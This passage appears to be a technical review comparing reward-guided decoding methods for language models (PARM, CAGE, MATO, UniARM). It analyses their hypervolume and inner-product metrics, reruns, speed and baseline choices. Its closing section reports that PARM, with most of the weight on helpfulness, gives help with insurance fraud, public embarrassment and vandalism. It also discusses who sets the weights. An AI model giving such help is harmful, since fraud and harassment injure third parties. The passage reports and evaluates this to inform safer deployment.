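| Alpaca-7B | PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| Alpaca-7B | CAGE+ | 176.60 | 0.667 |
| Alpaca-7B | CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 |
| Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 262.23 | 0.722 |
| Alpaca-65B | PARM | 221.96 | 0.657 |
| Alpaca-65B | CAGE | 356.32 | 0.828 |

On the smaller base model, CAGE's HV is 155% above PARM's and its MIP 58% above. (The paper's text claims gains of more than 200% and 150%, which its own table does not support.)

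The CAGE+ row is the most informative because CAGE+ and PARM use the same reward model. CAGE+ queries that model only at the extremes, where one objective has all the weight, and mixes the results during decoding. Its HV is 72% higher than PARM's, even though it doesn't use anything the model learned about intermediate preferences.

Some of this gain may come from stronger steering. At CAGE's setting of τ = 0.1, an objective in the two-token example that assigns the first token a value of only 1 would raise its probability to 0.88, while PARM's rule at β = 1 would give 0.73 for the same log ratio. Testing a plain weighted sum at several strengths would show how much the bidding itself contributes. The source of CAGE's rewards is also unclear. According to the paper's main text, the models that graded the responses also supplied the initial rewards, but the appendix names GenARM's ARMs as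 the source. If the grading models were also used for steering, CAGE's scores are inflated.

With three objectives, Chen and colleagues compared CAGE only with GenARM, and the HV was almost the same (7.26 against 7.17). CAGE did worse than GenARM at trading off harmlessness and humor.

CAGE is also slow. It took 67.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM, and the solver accounts for about two-thirds of CAGE's time. However, CAGE can add an objective with one new ARM, without retraining the others. It is training-free, as the paper calls it, only for someone who already has GenARM's ARMs. CAGE+ depends on PARM's reward model, so it has the same problem with new objectives as PARM.

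### MATO: rewards from a prompt

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do without trained reward models, which are hard to obtain when users keep bringing new objectives. In MATO, an objective is a description in words, such as "use concise language". The base model runs once with this description c_k in its prompt and once without it, and the reward for a token is

β log [π_base(v | s, c_k) / π_base(v | s)]

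This is DPO's log ratio with a prompted model in place of a tuned one. Adding an objective takes one more sentence in the prompt, whereas PARM would need labeled preference pairs and a new training run.

MATO also changes the preference weights as the response grows. If R_k is the total reward for objective k so far, its new weight is proportional to α_k · exp(−R_k/τ), so an objective that has fallen behind gains influence. This can override the user's preferences. With τ = 1, as in the experiments, user weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become equal once the favored objective leads by 1.4 in total reward. Totals can grow with the length of the response, and Luo and colleagues note that early imbalances can persist in them. On 100 queries, a moving average that discounts older tokens did slightly better than the plain sum.

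To choose a token, MATO multiplies the prompted distributions together, using the new weights as exponents, and includes one more distribution from a prompt that lists every objective. It then makes 80 small updates that amplify the difference from the unprompted model.

Luo and colleagues did not test PARM. Their main comparison used 945 queries with four preferences each, and GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the base model, MATO averaged 4.30. Listing the preferences in the prompt averaged 4.19, and OPAD, an earlier method that steers with a single combined prompt, averaged 4.28. MATO led by more in a separate test with six preferences, scoring 3.88 against 3.51 for the plain prompt and 3.65 for OPAD. A good prompt may be enough when there are only a few objectives and the base model can already follow them.

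For each token, MATO makes k + 2 passes through the base model, where k is the number of objectives, so the computation it needs depends on the base model's size. With two objectives and a 65-billion-parameter base model, MATO makes four passes through the large model, while PARM makes one, plus one through a 7-billion-parameter ARM. Running MATO's passes in parallel cut the time per token from 0.56 to 0.15 seconds with ten objectives, but the passes still use computing power.

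MATO also can't steer toward an objective that the base model can't interpret from a description. Luo and colleagues checked whether the prompt-based rewards ranked a response's objectives in the same order as an LLM judge, and the two agreed 66% to 72% of the time. PARM is trained on labeled examples, so it can learn an objective that is hard to put into words.

### Other reward models called PARM

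Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, had already used the acronym in January 2025 for their Potential Assessment Reward Model, which helps to generate images. They tested it mainly with Show-o, a model that builds an image out of tokens over 18 steps. Show-o starts 20 images for the same prompt, and the reward model, a fine-tuned vision-language model, evaluates them in three stages:

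1. At each step, it judges whether the partial image is clear enough to assess. With Show-o this usually happens between steps 8 and 12.
2. Once an image is clear, it judges whether the finished version could match the prompt, and generation stops for those that fail.
3. It picks the best of the finished images.

This raised Show-o's score from 0.53 to 0.67 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks details such as the number, color and position of objects. Using a reward model that scored only finished images raised it to 0.63. The paper's headline score of 0.77 also required training Show-o further with DPO.

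An extended version, PARM++, adds reflection. If the chosen image doesn't match the prompt, PARM++ describes what is wrong and Show-o generates the image again, up to three times. Show-o needed extra fine-tuning to use these descriptions, and this lowered its score without PARM++ to 0.51. Adding PARM++ raised the score to 0.61 without reflection and 0.70 with it.

The Potential Assessment Reward Model selects among images that Show-o generates in the usual way. It has no preference vector and does not alter next-token probabilities.

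A third PARM is the Pipeline-Adapted Reward Model (Fan, Shao and colleagues, April 2026). It selects among candidate outputs in a two-stage process that turns an optimization problem into a mathematical formulation and then into code. It learns from whether the final code works.

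## What the experiments and later reruns show

Almost every comparison between PARM and other methods uses two metrics, hypervolume (HV) and mean inner product (MIP). To compute them, researchers run a method at several preference vectors, score its responses to a set of test prompts, and average the scores for each objective. The list of average rewards for each preference vector is its outcome, q.

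### What the metrics can hide

HV is the volume that these outcomes dominate, measured from a reference point z, and MIP averages each outcome's inner product with its preference vector:

MIP = (1/N) Σ_n α⁽ⁿ⁾ · q⁽ⁿ⁾

where N is the number of preference vectors. The table applies both metrics to four invented methods, with z = (0, 0).

| Method | α = (1, 0) | α = (0.5, 0.5) | α = (0, 1) | HV | MIP |
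|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows α | (5, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 5) | 13 | 4.33 |
| Does the opposite | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (5, 1) | 13 | 1.67 |
| Always scores (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25 | 5 |
| Always scores (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) | 20.25 | 4.5 |

HV does not depend on which preference vector led to which outcome, so the first two methods tie. Their MIP differs, but a method can have a high MIP without responding to α at all. It is reasonable that the method that always scores (5, 5) wins, since no user would be worse off with it. The last method also beats the first on MIP, although a user who cares about only one objective would get 4.5 from it instead of 5. An average can also obscure low rewards for some users, which is why Lee and colleagues report the lowest weighted reward over the tested preference vectors as well. Lin and colleagues do not report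 this figure for PARM.

MIP also depends on the scales of the rewards. In the safety plots on Lin and colleagues' slides, helpfulness runs from about −2 to 6 and harmlessness from about −15 to 10. A one-point change on either axis counts equally in MIP, so the objective with the wider range has more influence. The zero point of these rewards is also arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so absolute differences in MIP are more informative than percentages. For example, adding 10 to every reward would add 10 to every MIP, and a rise from 0.80 to 2.59 (224%) would become one from 10.80 to 12.59 (17%).

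HV has a similar problem, because its ranking of methods can change with the reference point z. With z at (0, 0), the method that always scores (4.5, 4.5) has a higher HV than the one that follows α, 20.25 to 13. With z at (−10, −10), it has a lower HV, 210.25 to 213. Lin and colleagues define HV relative to z but do not give the value of z in the paper.

### PARM's original results

The safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of answers to mostly risky questions, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 1,500. Alpaca-7B was both the base model and the starting point for the autoregressive reward models. Two existing reward models scored the responses at 11 preference vectors, spaced 0.1 apart. In a second experiment, the 7-billion-parameter reward models guided Alpaca-65B.

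| Method | HV, 7B base | MIP, 7B base | HV, 65B base | MIP, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | – | – |
| MOD-w2s | – | – | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 |

PARM scored highest on both metrics with both base models. With the 7B base, GenARM had the second-highest HV but the lowest MIP. It could reach good outcomes, but they often didn't match the preference vectors used to produce them. Its outcomes also fell into separate clusters, while PARM's were more evenly spread. This could happen if GenARM's separately trained ARMs were on different scales, because the one with the larger scale would dominate until its weight became small.

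The assistant experiment added humor as a third objective. Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples from HH-RLHF and used a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA model to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They tested 36 preference vectors. The times below are for generating 512 tokens.

| Method | HV | MIP | Seconds | Trained parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-w2s | 42.92 | 0.92 | 58.98 | 4.59 |
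| GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 | 48.39 | 4.59 |
| PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 | 38.96 | 1.53 |

PARM's HV was 85% above GenARM's, its largest lead in any of these experiments. Three existing reward models graded the responses and presumably also supplied the training labels, since HH-RLHF has no labels for humor. If so, part of PARM's score could reflect quirks of these models. Lee and colleagues tested for this problem in their own comparison by regrading existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores of another method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply. Lin and colleagues do not report such a check.

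They did test how much PBLoRA's structure contributes, using three adapters of similar size on the safety task.

| Adapter | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-LoRA | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PBLoRA, preference-dependent block only | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| PBLoRA, both blocks | 113.38 | 2.59 |

All three versions train one ARM jointly on both objectives. The SVD-LoRA version had twice GenARM's MIP but only 2.5% more HV. This suggests that joint training mainly helps the output follow the preference vector, and that most of the HV gain depends on the adapter. Restoring the shared block produced the largest increase in HV, from 104.42 to 113.38. Lin and colleagues give one result per version, with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

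### The speed claim

In the assistant experiment, replacing three reward models with one cut the total time by only 19%, from 48.39 to 38.96 seconds, far short of the k-fold speedup that Lin and colleagues mention. If the base model takes b seconds and each reward model takes a, then b + 3a = 48.39 and b + a = 38.96, so a is about 4.7 and b about 34.2. The time spent on reward models fell by a factor of three, but they had taken only about 14 of the original 48 seconds, and the base model took the rest.

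The saving is larger when the ARMs are closer in size to the base model. *UniARM* reports 18.61 seconds for GenARM and 8.69 for PARM when 7-billion-parameter ARMs guide a 13-billion-parameter base model with three objectives, which makes PARM 2.1 times as fast. GenARM uses three ARMs and PARM uses one, so if time were proportional to parameter count, the ratio would be (13 + 21)/(13 + 7), or 1.7. GenARM's run probably included some overhead beyond the two extra ARMs.

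### How Lin and colleagues ran GenARM

Xu and colleagues had tested GenARM on the same safety dataset and base model, but with different settings. They trained the helpfulness ARM with β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness ARM with β_r = 0.01, so a preference of the same strength required a log-probability difference 50 times as large in the harmlessness ARM. During decoding, they kept the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to 1, so the harmlessness coefficient could reach 5.

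GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the base model's on 500 prompts, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. GenARM's Pareto front was better than that of Rewarded Soups and about as good as that of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model for every set of preference weights.

Lin and colleagues used β_r = 0.01 for both ARMs and coefficients that summed to 1. This limited GenARM's harmlessness ARM to a fifth of the coefficient that Xu and colleagues had allowed, which may have kept GenARM from reaching its safest outcomes. But PARM's coefficients also summed to 1, and a user would reasonably expect the weights to work without separate tuning for each objective. Yuancheng Xu, GenARM's lead author, also co-wrote the PARM paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. A stronger baseline would multiply each ARM's reward by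 a constant chosen on the 500 validation examples. This takes no retraining and would show how much of PARM's lead comes from better scaling alone.

On the safety task, PARM also trained for two epochs (passes through the data), while each of GenARM's ARMs trained for one. One argument for this is that PARM's loss gives each objective an average weight of one half, so each label counts as much in total over two epochs as it does in one epoch of GenARM's training. But PARM still receives about twice as many updates as either ARM, which could help it. Extra epochs can't explain the results on the assistant task, where every model trained for one epoch.

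### Two reruns with different outcomes

Two later papers repeated the safety comparison.

| Base model | Source | GenARM HV | PARM HV | GenARM MIP | PARM MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Lin and colleagues | 99.34 | 113.38 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-7B | *UniARM* | 97.68 | 108.95 | 1.78 | 2.75 |
| Alpaca-7B | Chen and colleagues | 110.66 | 102.64 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| Alpaca-65B | Lin and colleagues | 114.76 | 121.73 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
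| Alpaca-65B | *UniARM* | 111.72 | 120.85 | 1.99 | 3.52 |
| Alpaca-65B | Chen and colleagues | 262.23 | 221.96 | 0.722 | 0.657 |

*UniARM* reran the experiments with the original training settings, including the unequal number of epochs, but limited responses to 512 tokens instead of 1,024. With the 7B base, PARM's HV lead over GenARM fell only slightly, from 14.1% to 11.5%. Its MIP lead shrank from 1.79 points (224%) to 0.97 (54%), mainly because GenARM's MIP rose by 0.98, while PARM's rose by 0.16 and those of Rewarded Soups and MOD each rose by 0.21. The original GenARM figure of 0.80 therefore looks like an outlier, and 54% is the better estimate of PARM's MIP lead in this setup. The 65B results changed much less.

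Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking. With the 7B base, GenARM had 8% higher HV than PARM and almost the same MIP, and with the 65B base it led clearly on both. Their absolute numbers can't be compared with the others because their MIP values are on a much smaller scale. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The preference vectors in their plot give helpfulness a weight of 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves out both extremes.

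It is unclear which of these differences reversed the ranking. Chen and colleagues were promoting CAGE, so they had little reason to favor GenARM over PARM. Until someone varies the decoding rule and preference vectors separately, the evidence supports an advantage for PARM only under settings close to the original ones.

*UniARM* also repeated the three-objective comparison, using ARMs trained from Tulu-2-7B to guide Tulu-2-13B. GenARM scored 97.37 on HV and 1.07 on MIP, while PARM scored 119.16 and 1.21. PARM's HV was 22% higher than GenARM's, compared with 85% higher in the original experiment. The rerun used different models, PARM was trained for three epochs and GenARM for one, and decoding used β = 0.1, which makes the steering much stronger.

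### UniARM and feature entanglement

UniARM, the method that this paper introduced in February 2026, keeps PARM's single ARM but changes how the preference vector acts on it. A shared low-rank correction first produces the same features for every α. UniARM then scales and shifts each feature:

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η

Here h′ holds the shared features and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If h′ is (2, −1), with scaling factors of (1.5, 1) and shifts of (0, 0.5), the result is (3, −0.5). UniARM obtains γ and η by converting a short description of each objective into a vector, averaging these vectors using the preference weights, and passing the average through small matrices.

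UniARM also adds a second training loss. For each α, it uses the preference weights to combine the reward models' scores into a total for each of two responses, and labels the response with the higher total as better. The ARM learns from this overall label as well as the separate ones.

| Setting | PARM HV | UniARM HV | PARM MIP | UniARM MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 7B base | 108.95 | 129.16 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
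| Safety, 65B base | 120.85 | 131.81 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| Assistant, 13B base | 119.16 | 125.62 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

UniARM matched PARM's speed and number of trained parameters. Its gains in hypervolume ranged from 18.5% on the first task to 5.4% on the last.

*UniARM* attributes PARM's weaker results to feature entanglement. According to the paper, PARM's shared block picks up features specific to one objective and its preference-dependent block fails to isolate them, so the output drifts from the requested balance between objectives. The paper's ablation on the safety task provides some evidence about the cause.

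| Version | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| PARM's adapter | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM without the shared correction or overall label | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| UniARM without the overall label | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| Full UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The new adapter accounts for about 70% of the HV gain and 60% of the MIP gain, and the overall label accounts for the rest. That label comes from weighted reward-model scores, which MIP also measures. If the same reward models were used for both the label and the evaluation, as the paper's description suggests, UniARM was trained partly on the ranking used to evaluate it. Training PARM with the same extra loss would show whether this advantage is specific to UniARM.

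The adapter's gain does not establish entanglement either, because the two adapters also differ in the rank of the changes they can make. Both γ and η are linear in α, so UniARM's parameters, like PARM's, are a weighted average of k endpoints. But PARM's preference-dependent change to a weight matrix has rank at most 4, while UniARM rescales every row of the full matrix and can produce a change of much higher rank. UniARM might do better simply because its few parameters can produce these higher-rank changes.

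The direct evidence for entanglement consists of responses to two prompts. On the first, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 when the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9, and it fluctuated again between weights of 0.7 and 0.5. UniARM's helpfulness score also moved the wrong way, rising from −0.36 to 2.67 as the weight fell from 0.6 to 0.4. On the second prompt, PARM switched more abruptly from harmful to harmless answers than UniARM did.

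Two prompts are too few to separate a pattern from chance, and even with more prompts, irregular scores would not show the cause. A better test would check whether changing one objective's weight disturbs internal features tied to another objective, and whether preventing this improves the responses.

### Harmful requests and who sets the weights

With all the weight on helpfulness, PARM complies with harmful requests. As weight moves to harmlessness, it adds warnings, then suggests legal or kinder alternatives, and finally refuses. In Lin and colleagues' insurance-fraud example, equal weights produced advice to file accurate claims and consult a lawyer. The advice was mostly harmless but still framed as a way to avoid getting caught.

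The harmlessness weight at which PARM's answers change varies by request. When asked how to embarrass someone in public, PARM still gave suggestions at a harmlessness weight of 0.7, although it advised against using them. In one of *UniARM*'s examples, with equal weights, PARM explained how to vandalize a classroom, but it offered harmless ways to redecorate when the harmlessness weight rose to 0.6.

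Lin and colleagues single out no particular risk in their impact statement. *UniARM* acknowledges that people could misuse such a model and recommends adding safety filters. Neither paper settles who should choose the preference vector. Letting users choose makes sense for humor, because they bear most of the consequences. But fraud and harassment hurt other people, and the users most likely to set harmlessness to zero include those who want help causing harm.

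A company that offers the model to the public could therefore set a minimum weight for harmlessness and let users divide the rest. The classroom example shows that even a minimum of 0.5 would not guarantee safe answers, so the company would have to test the responses at each weight it allows, and probably filter them as well. Too high a minimum would make the model less helpful with harmless questions. People who run the models themselves can choose any α, and the 65B experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter ARM is enough to steer a much larger base model.
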